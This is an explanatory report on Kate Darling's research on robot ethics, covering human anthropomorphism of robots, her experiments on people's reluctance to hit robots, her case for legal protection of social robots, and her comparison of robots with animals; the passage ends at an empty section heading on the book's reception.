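# Kate Darling's work on robot ethics: anthropomorphism, the animal analogy and robot policy

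## Who Kate Darling is and what the work is about

Kate Darling is a legal scholar who studies human-robot interaction. Her work starts from the observation that people treat robots as if they were alive, even when they know exactly how the machines work. She argues that designers and lawmakers should plan for this response because they are unlikely to talk anyone out of it. Her 2021 book *The New Breed* argues that animals are a better comparison for robots than humans are. She did most of this work during a decade or so at the MIT Media Lab, during which she also held a fellowship at Harvard. Since September 2023 she has led ethics research at what is now the Robotics and AI (RAI) Institute.

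### From copyright to robots

Darling's background is in law and economics, a field that examines legal rules by the incentives they create. She wrote her doctorate on copyright at ETH Zurich. According to the Berkman Center's *Meet members of the 2013-2014 Berkman Community*, she had worked at the Media Lab since 2011 as its research specialist on intellectual property, and her own biography adds that she advised the lab's director on the subject. This training probably explains why she spends little time on whether a machine could have a mind, which philosophers may find odd. She asks how people behave around robots and how, given that behavior, a rule or a design choice would affect them.

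Darling came to robots through teaching. Around 2011, before finishing the doctorate, she taught a course at Harvard Law School with Lawrence Lessig, a law professor known for work on copyright and the internet. Robohub, a robotics news site, gives the course's title as "Robot Rights", while Darling's later biographies describe it as a course on robot ethics. *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013) shows that the subject had an audience by November 2013. It describes a lunch talk at Harvard that drew almost a hundred people, which forced the organizers to find a bigger room. Darling told the audience that she had taken up the subject because "Nobody else is", and that the ideas had little to do with the dissertation she was about to defend.

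Her host that day was the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a Harvard research center that dates from 1997 and studies how digital technology and society affect each other. It added Klein to its name in 2016 after a $15 million gift from Michael Klein, an alumnus of the law school (Berkman Klein Center, 2017). Its fellows work mainly in Cambridge, doing their own research alongside faculty and staff, while its affiliates are less closely involved and often work at institutions elsewhere.

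Darling was a fellow for five academic years. The Berkman Center announced her as a new fellow for 2013–14, and the Berkman Klein Center listed her as a returning fellow for 2017–18. She then became an affiliate, most likely in 2018–19, but the only evidence for this is an undated speaker biography, the Animal Law Conference's *Dr. Kate Darling*, which describes her as a former fellow and current affiliate. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) did not list her for 2019–20.

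Her work there is better documented for the early years. In July 2013 Darling told the Center's summer interns that she saw three gaps between law and robotics and would work on some combination of them. These were privacy as more devices around people collect data, liability when a machine that acts with some autonomy causes harm, and the social and ethical effects if robots become part of society rather than mere tools for it. The Berkman Center's *Annual Report* (2015) has the fullest account of the work that followed. In 2014–15 Darling ran experiments on people's "visceral responses to robots", presented two resulting papers at robotics and policy conferences, and wrote a chapter for the collection *Robot Law*. She also published on authors' rights to end copyright transfers, co-edited a book on creativity without intellectual property law, helped to organize a conference on that book's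 themes, and convened a working group for the Center. A good half of the year's output was still about intellectual property. For the next three years, the Center's announcements include little beyond her name, and it is hard to tell which work belonged to the fellowship and which to her job at MIT.

Darling is no longer at the MIT Media Lab or a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center, but many biographies are out of date. The MIT Media Lab's *Kate Darling* page lists her as a "Past Member" and "Former Research Scientist", and as a former Berkman Klein fellow. Edge's *Kate Darling* page mentions her 2021 book but still lists her as a Berkman fellow, years after the fellowship ended. Her own website has presented her MIT post and her current one as simultaneous.

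Darling's current employer, then called the AI Institute, announced on September 26, 2023 that it had hired her to lead a team that would run studies and experiments on robots in workplaces and public life, so that others could base ethics and policy decisions on data (The AI Institute, 2023). Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, funds the institute. According to The Robot Report, Hyundai launched it in 2022, a year after buying 80% of the robot manufacturer Boston Dynamics for about $880 million. The institute also builds robots, and its executive director, Marc Raibert, founded Boston Dynamics. Darling is therefore paid to study the ethics of robots by a corporate group that sells them. Her main arguments predate the job, which is a reason not to read them as her employer's position, but anything she has said about regulation since 2023 calls for a little more care.

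### What counts as a robot

In this report, a robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings, makes some decisions on its own and acts on the world. People in the field dispute the definition. In his book *Robot Futures* (2013), the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh advised readers never to ask a roboticist what a robot is, because the answer changes too quickly. A thermostat senses and acts, but few people would call it a robot. The bomb-disposal machines that armies call robots are mostly moved by remote control, so they don't meet the decision-making requirement, but some of Darling's best cases involve them. The definition excludes software without a body, such as a chatbot.

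A social robot is a robot designed to interact with people through social cues such as voice, gaze or gesture. One example is a robot dog that looks up at its owner. People also respond socially to robot vacuum cleaners, but these are not social robots because they are designed to clean floors.

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute feelings, intentions or other human qualities to things that are not human. Scientists often use the word as a criticism, for instance of a colleague who reads too much into a rat's behavior. Darling means it more neutrally, as a regular and fairly predictable human behavior that can do good or harm depending on how designers and companies use it.

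### From minefields to living rooms

Darling often opens with a story from the American military. The robotics physicist Mark Tilden had built a machine to clear minefields by stepping on the mines. It was about five feet long, with legs like a stick insect's, and it lost a leg in each explosion. During a live test in Arizona, it kept going until it was dragging itself along on its one remaining leg. The test was a success from an engineer's point of view, but the colonel in command ordered it stopped and called it inhumane.

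Darling got the story from a 2007 article by the *Washington Post* journalist Joel Garreau, who heard it from Tilden. It is the designer's recollection of what an unnamed officer said, so it is weak evidence by itself. Julie Carpenter provides better evidence in research published in 2013, for which she interviewed 23 American military bomb-disposal specialists. They named their robots, and some described feeling angry or sad when one was destroyed, or even holding a funeral for it. They also maintained that none of this affected their decisions in the field. Carpenter was less sure, since a soldier who is attached to a robot might hesitate to send it into the danger it was built to face.

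The civilian examples are milder and far more common. The Roomba is a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner with no face and no voice to speak of. Darling likes to cite a figure from its manufacturer, iRobot, that more than 80% of Roombas have names. Taken alone, this proves little, since people also name boats and cars. More telling is another report from the company, that some customers with a broken Roomba turned down a new replacement and asked for their own machine back. An identical appliance would have cleaned just as well, so these owners evidently cared about the individual one. (Darling is in no position to mock them. Her biography lists three Pleos, toy robot dinosaurs, named Yochai, Peter and Mr. Spaghetti.)

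Darling points to owners of AIBO, the robot dog that Sony introduced in 1999, who felt guilty over how they treated the machine, as they might over a neglected pet. *Hardware Companions?* (2003), by Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman, analyzed 6,438 postings in online forums for AIBO owners. About 60% of the forum members wrote of the robot as having mental states such as intentions or feelings, and a similar share wrote of a social bond with it. Forum members are enthusiasts, so these figures are probably high for owners in general. Only 12% wrote of the robot as having moral standing, for example as something that deserves respect or has rights, which suggests that people can feel bad about a robot dog without believing that anyone has wronged it.

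People can react to robots as if they were alive even when they understand the technology. Darling's example is Kismet, a robot head with large eyes, movable ears and red lips, which Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s to study social exchange between people and machines. Students in the robotics laboratory who worked near Kismet put up a curtain because they felt watched, though they knew as well as anyone that the robot had no awareness of them. If that holds more widely, consumer education or a printed reminder that the product is only a machine will be less effective than one would hope.

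### Why movement matters

A robot shaped like a stick insect, the disc-shaped Roomba and a mechanical dog look very different, but they all move. In a 2012 paper on legal protection for social robots, Darling traced the human response to robots to three features. The robot is a physical object that shares a space with the person, it seems to move of its own accord, and, if it is a social robot, it gives cues that people read as signs of a state of mind. The Roomba has only the first two features, which are apparently enough for people to give it a name.

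The argument about movement is that people constantly sort the things around them into objects, which stay put unless something pushes them, and agents, which move for reasons of their own. They do this quickly and without deliberation, plausibly because mistaking a predator for a rock was more dangerous for our ancestors than the reverse. When a robot vacuum cleaner stops, turns and sets off in a direction its owner didn't expect, the owner sees it as an agent. The owner then readily explains its movements by what it wants, and feels sorry for it when it gets stuck under the sofa.

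Psychologists had evidence that people anthropomorphize objects long before household robots existed. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a small circle move around a rectangle. They asked a first group of 34 simply to write down what happened. Although the shapes had no faces, all but one student described them as living beings, usually people, and many told a story about a pair fleeing a bully.

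The same experiment complicates Darling's emphasis on physical presence, because the triangles were only pictures on a screen. A body is therefore not necessary, though it does seem to add something. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) had a robot ask people to do small tasks, including throwing a pile of books into the trash. People were more willing to carry out this odd request when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on live video. The study measured compliance, so it supports Darling's claim about attachment only indirectly.

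### Dolls and machines that ask for something

Children have long loved dolls and stuffed animals, so a skeptic could accept all of this and still see nothing new in it. Darling answers with a distinction borrowed from Sherry Turkle, an MIT scholar who has studied people's relationships with computers since the 1970s. Turkle set it out at length in *Alone Together* (2011).

In Turkle's account, a child playing with a doll decides everything the doll does and feels. A girl who has broken her mother's crystal may line up her dolls and punish them, and so work through her own guilt. Because the dolls do nothing on their own, she can give them whatever role she needs. Turkle calls this projection. A robot or electronic pet, by contrast, behaves in ways the child has not chosen. It makes eye contact, complains, or signals that it is hungry, and the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized virtual pet from the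 1990s, "died" if its owner ignored it for too long. Turkle found that children who looked after such devices came to feel that the devices needed them and even cared for them in return. She calls this second relation engagement.

Turkle's distinction is less clear in practice. A Roomba seeks attention only occasionally, when it needs help, and an owner who finds it brave or stupid is projecting much as the girl with the dolls does. Kismet and AIBO fit Turkle's second category far better because their makers designed them to seek attention. This difference matters for policy because a company can adjust how often and how insistently its product seeks attention, while nobody controls what a child reads into a rag doll.

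Turkle and Darling draw different conclusions. Turkle fears that people will settle for machines that only perform affection and will lose patience with one another. Darling thinks people can have several kinds of relationship at once, as they do with pets, and worries more about who designs the machine and for what purpose. She also used a workshop with Pleo robot dinosaurs to test whether people who have spent some time with a robot will hesitate to hurt it.

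## Experiments on hurting robots, and the case for protecting them by law

### The Geneva workshop

In 2008, Darling urged a friend to pick up her new Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, by the tail to see what it would do. A Pleo has a tilt sensor, so it squirms and whimpers when held this way, and it gets louder the longer it hangs. Darling knew exactly how the toy worked, but she soon couldn't bear it. She told her friend to put the Pleo down and petted it to make it feel better. In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, an excerpt from *The New Breed*, Darling (2021) traces her interest in empathy for robots to that moment.

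In early 2013, Darling and Hannes Gassert tried something similar on strangers at Lift, a conference in Geneva that Gassert helped organize. About 30 people, most of them between 25 and 40, split into five groups with one Pleo each. For 45 minutes they played with the robots, named them and dressed them up for a fashion show. Darling and Gassert then had the groups leash their robots to the table legs during a coffee break. Afterwards they announced that the robots had tried to escape and demanded that the groups physically punish them. People protested, or tapped the robots softly on the back. One woman took out her robot's batteries to spare it the pain.

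Darling and Gassert next uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet, and nobody would use them. They offered to spare a group's robot if one of its members smashed another group's, but the woman who agreed to try ended up petting the dinosaur instead. One man struck his own group's Pleo with the hatchet only after Darling and Gassert threatened to destroy all the robots.

Darling herself writes that the workshop "wasn't science". All the groups played with the robots for the same 45 minutes, so there was no comparison group, such as people who had just met the robots or had played with an ordinary toy. The participants were watching one another and giggling, and refusing may have been part of the fun. They may also have been reluctant to wreck an expensive gadget, though Darling doubts it. She had expected some people to insist that it was only a robot, and had planned an informal comparison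 to see whether more violence would change their minds, but nobody took that position. Accounts of the workshop also differ. Zuckerman, writing up Darling's Harvard talk later that year, describes six robots and a group of legal scholars.

### A mallet and a toy insect

For a proper test, Darling worked with Palash Nandy, a master's student at MIT, and Cynthia Breazeal, who had built Kismet. They asked 101 people, one at a time, to hit a small robot with a mallet. They used a Hexbug Nano, a cheap toy that scuttles like an insect, because Darling wanted something less lovable than a baby dinosaur. They published the results in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015).

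Each participant first watched a Hexbug that either moved about or lay still. Some then read a personal story about "Frank", who was friendly, easily distracted and fond of the color red. Others read an experience story about a nameless "object" that had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. This made six conditions of 16 to 18 people each. The experimenter then handed the participant the mallet and told them to strike "Frank" or "the object".

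The researchers used video to time the gap between the instruction and the blow. They counted a refusal as one second longer than the longest measured hesitation. Afterwards, the participants filled in parts of a standard empathy questionnaire, including the scale for empathic concern, which measures a person's general tendency to feel compassion for others.

| Comparison | Mean hesitation | p-value |
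|---|---|---|
| Personal story v. no story | 5.44 s v. 3.53 s | < 0.045 |
| Experience story v. no story | 6.06 s v. 3.53 s | < 0.047 |
| Moving v. still robot | 4.84 s v. 5.13 s | not significant |
| Either story v. none, still robot | 6.45 s v. 2.58 s | < 0.004 |
| Either story v. none, moving robot | 5.05 s v. 4.44 s | < 0.384 |
| High v. low empathic concern | 6.39 s v. 3.55 s | < 0.005 |

Participants hesitated about two seconds longer with either story. A name was apparently unnecessary, since they hesitated at least as long over the nameless object as over Frank. Darling tends to leave this detail out of her later accounts. In Science Friday's *How Strong Is The Human-Robot Bond?*, where she called the study "just a little experiment", she described only the version with Frank.

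The evidence that the stories had an effect is weaker than the averages suggest. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the stories did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The two main story results barely meet that threshold, even with one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double both p-values. Testing two stories also gives two chances for a difference to appear by luck. The usual correction for this lowers the threshold to 0.025, which neither result meets. Darling and colleagues corrected several of their other comparisons in this way, but not these two.

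The result for still robots is much stronger and holds after correcting for four comparisons. However, the researchers pooled the two stories for it in a follow-up to the main tests, so it needs replication. Also, people in the no-story groups read nothing, so some of the delay could come from having just read any text.

Movement made no significant difference, which doesn't fit well with an account of anthropomorphism that puts so much weight on it. The researchers suggest that feelings about insects may explain the result. Some participants mentioned disliking cockroaches, so the scuttling may have made some people quicker to strike and others slower. Another possibility is that the stories led people to expect more than the toy's simple movements could deliver.

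The link between hesitation and empathic concern is probably the most valuable result. If people hesitated only because they didn't want to break something, it is hard to see why compassionate people would take nearly three seconds longer than others. But this is a correlation, and considerate people may also worry more about other people's property. Studies also disagree on which kind of empathy matters. In a study of robot "torture" videos by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues, reactions correlated with a tendency to identify with fictional characters, which had no significant effect in the Hexbug experiment. Another study asked people which robot they would save from an earthquake and found no relationship with empathy scores.

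In the closest follow-up, *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) asked people why they had hesitated to hit a robot. They had participants spend about ten minutes with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, and then told them to hit it hard once on the head. They stopped anyone who stood up to do it, and analyzed interviews with 65 people, only three of whom had refused. Thirty had needed time to take in the instruction, 25 had thought about the cost, and 18 had been preoccupied with the mallet, which was heavier than some expected. But 33 spoke of the robot as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Pepper is expensive, whereas Darling and colleagues gave every participant a Hexbug to keep, so money should have mattered less in their experiment. But anyone needs a few seconds to process such an odd request, and measuring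 how long people hesitate doesn't separate that time from hesitation caused by empathy.

### When to give a robot a name

In *'Who's Johnny?'* (2015), a chapter for the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*, Darling draws a practical lesson from the experiment. She argues that because people respond to framing, meaning how someone introduces and describes a robot, framing can encourage anthropomorphism where it is useful and discourage it elsewhere. She distinguishes robots by whether their job depends on bonding. Robots for companionship, education or therapy work partly because people grow attached to them. With robots for bomb disposal, search and rescue or surgery, attachment can be inefficient or even dangerous. On this view, a nursing home should give its robot seal a name and a story, while an army should describe its bomb-disposal robot as a tool.

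Names and stories are an attractive way to do this because they take almost no effort, whereas engineers usually have to design a robot's movement around getting from place to place. But in the Hexbug experiment, stories had a clear effect only when the robots lay still. Most working robots move, so the experiment gives weaker support for applying the advice to them.

Later studies with physical robots are also discouraging. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues showed 77 people online a picture of NAO, a small humanoid robot. Those who read a description that suggested a mind rated the robot as having more of one. The researchers then had 99 students read one of the two descriptions and play a puzzle game with the real robot. This time the description had no significant effect on how much of a mind the students saw in it, and the two groups' moral concern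 for it was almost identical (5.13 against 5.12). The study was too small to rule out a weak effect. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues introduced a robot to 22 young children as either a new friend or a machine. They found small differences in where the children looked, but none in whether the children said goodbye or thought the robot should finish its turn in a game.

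Stories seem to work better online. Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić's *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (2024) found that a sad story made its 220 online participants more willing to help a failing robot. Framing can also reduce concern. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who read about robots dying in hazardous work gave robots an average moral concern score of 35, compared with 51 in the control group. This offers some support for Darling's advice to armies, but the bomb-disposal specialists whom Carpenter interviewed knew how dangerous their robots' work was, and some became attached anyway.

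### The 2012 argument for legal protection

Darling's legal argument predates these experiments. She presented the full paper at the We Robot conference in April 2012, and it later became her chapter in *Robot Law*. *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2012), a shorter version for a general audience, starts with the difference between a robot pet and a toaster. Neither feels anything, but people treat them differently, and she thinks the law may eventually treat them differently too.

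Her evidence is animal law, which she argues follows popular sentiment more than biology. Many Americans are appalled at eating horses, and the country has had bans on slaughtering them for meat, although no biological difference explains why cows should be treated worse. Campaigners for whales got little attention until the public heard recordings of whale song. People who care enough about an animal also want rules for how other owners treat theirs, such as bans on farmers mistreating their own chickens. Darling reasons that if people come to feel about robots as they do about pets, some will ask for similar rules.

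Besides explaining why such a law might come about, Darling gave a reason to want one. She drew on Immanuel Kant, who held that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people as well. Kant's concern was the character of the person doing the harm, so the argument can extend to a robot that feels nothing. Darling's example is a parent who stops a toddler from kicking a robot pet, partly because the toy is expensive but also because the child might learn that it is fine to kick a cat. A general law would discourage such behavior even where no parent is watching, and might spare a child from seeing older children "torture" a robot like the one at home.

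Darling acknowledged that such a law would be hard to write. Her tentative definition covers objects that have a body, show some autonomous behavior, and were designed specifically to interact socially with humans. That would leave out the military robots that soldiers become fond of, but a looser definition could cover far too much. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as mistreatment. YouTube faced a version of this problem in 2019, when it removed videos of robot combat competitions as animal cruelty and had to reinstate them. Once a law passed, the state would have to enforce it, owners would lose some control over their property, and companies might invest less in developing robots.

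### The objections

Most people first object that robots don't suffer. Darling agrees, so she needs the Kantian argument, but this makes it hard to say where protection should stop. At the 2013 Harvard talk, one listener asked whether people would worry as much about someone torturing stuffed animals. Darling replied with Turkle's finding that children distinguish stuffed animals from robots. She also recalled a woman who said she could happily torture a robot and asked whether this made her a bad person. Darling's answer was yes. But when a man in the audience admitted to blowing up Furbies, talking robot toys, as a teenager, she excused him because Furbies are annoying. She was presumably joking, but a law based on sentiment would also protect robots according to how people feel about them, and a company could get its products protected by giving them bigger eyes.

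Other critics think the debate is a distraction. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in a 2010 essay, "Robots Should Be Slaves", that robots are tools that people own, and that treating them as more leads people to misallocate resources and responsibility. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued in "Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead" (2020) that robots are not the kind of thing that can have rights, and that the debate draws attention away from the harm machines already do to people through bias, exploited labor and lost privacy.

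Darling replies that people don't use up empathy like coins in a video game. Parents love a second child as much as the first. She cites a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino in which Americans who favored government help with health care were also much likelier to support animal rights. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that people who feel for robots will care less about humans. It is a less convincing answer to Birhane and van Dijk, who object to what scholars and lawmakers work on, because scholars and lawmakers do have limited time.

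### Whether cruelty carries over to people

The Kantian argument also depends on the factual claim that mistreating robots makes people treat each other worse. Even for animals, the evidence is incomplete. Animal abuse and child abuse often occur together, and many American states require professionals who find one to report it to investigators of the other. But the two may occur together because some people are cruel to everyone, and Darling describes the research on whether abusing animals makes children more violent as mixed.

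Attacking a robot seems unlikely to let people work off their anger harmlessly. *If it doesn’t have a soul, it doesn’t hurt?*, a study of bullying and conversational AI, notes that research has consistently failed to support the idea that venting reduces aggression, and that venting tends to increase it.

Recent experiments show that dealing with a machine can affect how people treat the next person they meet. Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, found in two studies with 1,261 people that participants rated a stranger's work more negatively after working with an AI than after working with what they took to be a human. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had 4,171 people play a game in which each player can cooperate with or exploit the other. All first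 played with a bot, but some believed it was a person. In the first of the two experiments, those who knew it was a bot had about half the odds of cooperating with a real person afterwards, compared with those who believed it was a person. Neither paper tests the Kantian claim directly, because participants worked or played with a machine and were not asked to abuse it.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, come closer. They told people with supervisory jobs to praise ChatGPT, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral while they worked on two tasks. Each participant then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a required testing step in a product rollout. The blame group's emails were more hostile than the praise group's (2.08 against 1.21). But the researchers report no difference between blame and a neutral tone, so praising the chatbot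 may have made people kinder. The participants were also following instructions and wrote only one email, shortly afterwards, so the study is weak evidence about how growing up kicking a robot dog would affect a child.

Research led by Hye-young Kim raises a problem for the advice in "Who's Johnny?". People became more willing to mistreat humans when AI seemed more humanlike, according to LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*. The proposed explanation is that people who see machines as more human start to see humans as more like machines. If so, encouraging anthropomorphism in a nursing home could lead people to treat the staff worse, even if they are kind to the robot.

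Darling has grown more cautious about the Kantian argument. In *Don't Kick the Robot*, a magazine column, Darling (2023) calls it a good argument only if there is enough evidence for it, and says that there isn't a solid answer yet. She turns instead to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that people who spend their free time torturing robots are not developing the traits that make for a good life, whether or not they go on to hurt anyone. Vallor's argument doesn't require evidence that cruelty to robots makes people more likely to hurt others, but it is a weaker basis for legislation. A listener at Darling's Harvard talk had made much the same point ten years earlier, saying that the law generally deals with the consequences of people's actions rather than their character.

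### From a proposal to a prediction

By 2021 Darling had moved away from her earlier suggestion of protecting robots in order to protect people. When Selinger (2021) asked her about it in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, an interview published that April, she said that the evidence wasn't there. The shift is smaller than it sounds, since the original abstract, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Silicon Rights* (2012), had already called the analysis "descriptive".

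Instead, she offered a forecast based on the history of animal protection. Nineteenth-century campaigners, she told Selinger, couldn't persuade the public to protect animals for their own sake, so they argued that people who were cruel to animals would be cruel to humans. They had no evidence for this, but the argument caught on, helped by a prejudice that the lower classes beat their animals and were a danger to everyone else. Darling expects that people will similarly feel uncomfortable about violence towards some lifelike robots and pass laws against it, much as they protect some animals while eating others.

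Some evidence suggests that sympathy for robots will be selective. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot, and found that how humanlike the robot was determined whether viewers gave it moral consideration. But sympathy doesn't necessarily produce laws. Most of the Geneva participants, who had just refused to hit a toy dinosaur, said that legal protection for robots would be ridiculous. Darling compares them with people who once disliked cruelty to animals but were reluctant to pass laws against it. The comparison may prove right, but animals feel pain and robots don't. The prediction also has no date, so it is hard to disprove.

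Selinger asked whether this meant that arbitrary reactions, such as finding one robot cute and another annoying, would decide which robots the law protects. Darling said yes, but added, "I'm not saying it's the best path." She hoped that talking about robots would make people examine more closely how they choose which nonhumans to care about.

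## Comparing robots with animals instead of humans

In *The New Breed* (2021), Darling proposes that people think about robots by drawing on their history with animals instead of comparing robots with humans. The first part of the book covers work, weapons and responsibility for harm, and the second covers companionship. The third covers violence, empathy and rights, and includes her forecast about robot protection laws.

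### Four faults and a false determinism

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot with a realistic face, and reporters called Darling to ask whether robots deserved human rights. She considered the announcement a publicity stunt and was more curious about why it got so much attention. She thinks it did because people in the West know robots mainly from science fiction, which tends to present them as artificial humans who turn on their makers. The word "robot" comes from a Czech play about a workers' uprising. Darling notes that the play also ran in Japan, but that friendlier robots, such as the cartoon hero Astro Boy, later became more popular there.

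Darling argues that comparing robots with humans causes four problems. It confuses people about what machines can do and makes them too afraid of losing their jobs. It also muddles responsibility for harm, because people start to wonder whether the robot is to blame. Finally, it causes panic about emotional attachment to robots, because a robot that seems like a kind of person also seems like a rival to real friends and partners.

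Darling mainly objects that comparing robots with humans leads to "a false determinism", the assumption that robots will inevitably take over human jobs and replace human relationships. People who assume this stop looking for other ways to design robots or organize workplaces around them. In an interview printed with Michael Marinetto's review in *Times Higher Education* (2021), she called the idea that robots "can, will and should replace humans" a self-fulfilling prophecy.

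The animal analogy starts from what robots and animals have in common. Both can sense, make their own decisions, act on the world, learn and be unpredictable. They also perceive the world differently from humans, which is why an animal can often do things that its owner can't. Darling doesn't claim that robots feel anything, and writes that they suffer no differently than "a kitchen blender". She also grants that robots and animals have different abilities. A dog can't learn to vacuum a floor, but it copes with surprises better than any machine.

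Darling describes the comparison with animals as a thought exercise, which makes it hard to refute by pointing out more differences between dogs and robots. Critics can still ask whether it answers particular questions, such as what will happen to jobs, better than the human comparison does.

### Oxen, pigeons and jobs

Darling's model of a good working partnership is the one between people and the honeyguide, an African bird that eats beeswax. Honeyguides are much better than people at finding beehives, which are often high up in trees, but they need someone to open the hives. The bird leads people to a hive, the people take the honey, and the bird eats the exposed comb and grubs.

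She sees the same pattern in animals that people have trained. An ox can pull a plow for hours, but the farmer decides where to plow and what to plant. A carrier pigeon covers long distances quickly, but a person writes the message. Dolphins use echolocation to find mines in murky water where a diver would see little, and people dispose of them. In a review essay on *The New Breed*, Francisca Grommé, Adriaan Odendaal and Jannes ten Berge (2023) stress that such partnerships changed what people could do as well as how fast they did it. Pigeons, for example, let people communicate and trade over greater distances.

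The closest robotic equivalent Darling gives is in Western Australia, where driverless trucks carry iron ore for the mining company Rio Tinto. A team almost a thousand miles away in Perth coordinates and monitors them from an air-conditioned control center. In her view, the company moved the human work to a safer place rather than eliminating it, though she concedes such systems may change a mine's staffing needs.

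These examples show that machines can supplement people, but not that they usually will. Oxen also did work that people would otherwise have done with hoes. For people worried about their jobs, the horse may be a more relevant comparison than the honeyguide. Tractors and trucks displaced most working horses within a few decades, and the economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the early 1980s that human workers might be displaced in the same way.

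Darling's claims about the past are better supported. Drawing on her book, Marinetto points out that factories have used robots since the 1960s without causing mass unemployment, and that the World Bank concluded in 2019 that technology had created more work than it had destroyed. Marinetto uses this history to counter forecasts like that of a 2013 University of Oxford study, which put almost half of US employment at high risk of automation within ten to twenty years. But most robots since the 1960s have been able to do only a few tasks, so their history is a weaker guide to how machines that can learn many tasks will affect employment.

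At Talent Arena, a technology event in Barcelona, Darling also argued in 2026 that companies, not robots, are responsible for job losses. According to Mobile World Capital's *Robotics and expectations*, she said companies are rewarded for quick profits and lower costs, not for decisions that support their workers. She recalled the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, in her account, were protesting against employers who used new machinery as an excuse to worsen working conditions.

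This is probably right, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge of false determinism. If companies profit from cutting staff, many will buy machines that let them do it, whatever analogy the engineers used. Darling seems to recognize this, since her remedies are political. She wants policies to retrain workers, and she said in a spring lecture at Duke University that people could choose to invest in technology that helps workers do their jobs better, according to Duke Sanford, the university's public policy school. The analogy can help people imagine that choice, but it doesn't give companies a reason to invest that way.

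### Robots as pets

Darling makes a similar argument about companionship. When dogs became part of the American family, she told Selinger, some psychologists worried that owners would become less capable of warm relationships with people or stop having babies. She thinks they were obviously wrong. She agrees that robots offer nothing close to human care. But where a nursing home can't bring in therapy animals, a robot can do some of what the animals would, and she considers this better than nothing.

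The pet precedent shows that people have exaggerated this kind of fear before. How much it tells us about robots depends on how similar they are to pets, and Turkle's distinction between dolls and machines that seek attention is an objection to the comparison. Companies build sociable robots to win their owners' affection, whereas a dog has needs of its own and wasn't built for that purpose. Turkle also worries that a child can become attached to a robot pet and then switch it off when it gets boring, which is poor practice for relationships with anyone who has needs.

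Darling could reply that dogs are partly products too, since breeders have selected them for friendliness and appealing looks over many generations. But a company can alter a robot after selling it and compare a million robots to find out which whimper works best, which a breeder can't do with dogs. Turkle's objection therefore still holds, at least for robots that stay connected to their makers.

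The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to robot pets on different grounds. In *The march of the robot dogs* (2002), he argued that people can benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is. He thought this violated a weak duty to see the world accurately, and concluded that it is unethical to make robots that encourage the delusion. But many owners seem to enjoy these machines without being deceived, just as readers can cry over a novel without believing its characters are real. ZDNet's *The New Breed book review* notes that a mechanical pet can't respond emotionally to attention, so anyone who plays fetch with it is doing so purely for themselves.

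Darling would rather discuss specific harms than debate whether attachment to a robot is inherently wrong. She asks, for example, whether a device like AIBO could be used to take advantage of an elderly uncle under current market conditions.

### The objection that animals can suffer

Other scholars had compared robots with animals well before *The New Breed*. David Calverley asked in 2005 whether the animal rights movement offered useful analogies for humanlike robots. In 2009 Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed a "Robots as Animals" framework for legal liability. By 2018 the comparison was common enough that Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio published a paper against it, "Why robots should not be treated like animals".

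According to ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, a summary from Johnson's research group, Johnson and Verdicchio accept many of the similarities, including that people can train both robots and animals, become attached to both, and be helped or harmed by either. But they object that people have moral duties to animals because animals can suffer. Robots can't suffer, so the comparison gives no reason to think that people have duties to robots.

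This does little to weaken Darling's case, since she agrees that robots feel nothing. Another of their arguments is a bigger problem for her. If cruelty to humanlike robots did make people crueler to one another, lawmakers could restrict what people do to robots, as Darling suggested in 2012. But they could also restrict how companies design robots, so that the machines look less human and show no signs of pain. Someone who starts from animal protection could easily overlook this option, because nobody has it with dogs.

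John Danaher, replying to the paper in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), agrees that designers have this option but doubts that it would be easy to use, because people tend to identify with anything that seems to act on its own, and acting on its own is much of what makes a machine a robot. Danaher also rejects the flat claim that robots can't suffer, arguing that behavior is the best evidence we have of another creature's feelings. He thinks people should treat a robot as having moral status if it consistently behaves as if it were sentient. Darling doesn't need this argument, and it would be hard to reconcile with her remark about the blender.

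Danaher defends the analogy more modestly than Darling does. He thinks it can help in some conversations, such as with someone who believes a machine's autonomy excuses its maker, because nobody thinks a horse's autonomy excuses its owner. But he points out that "animal" covers everything from sea slugs to chimpanzees, and that people disagree about how to treat most of them. Comparing a robot with an animal therefore settles very little unless the comparison specifies which animal and which question.

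### How reviewers received the book

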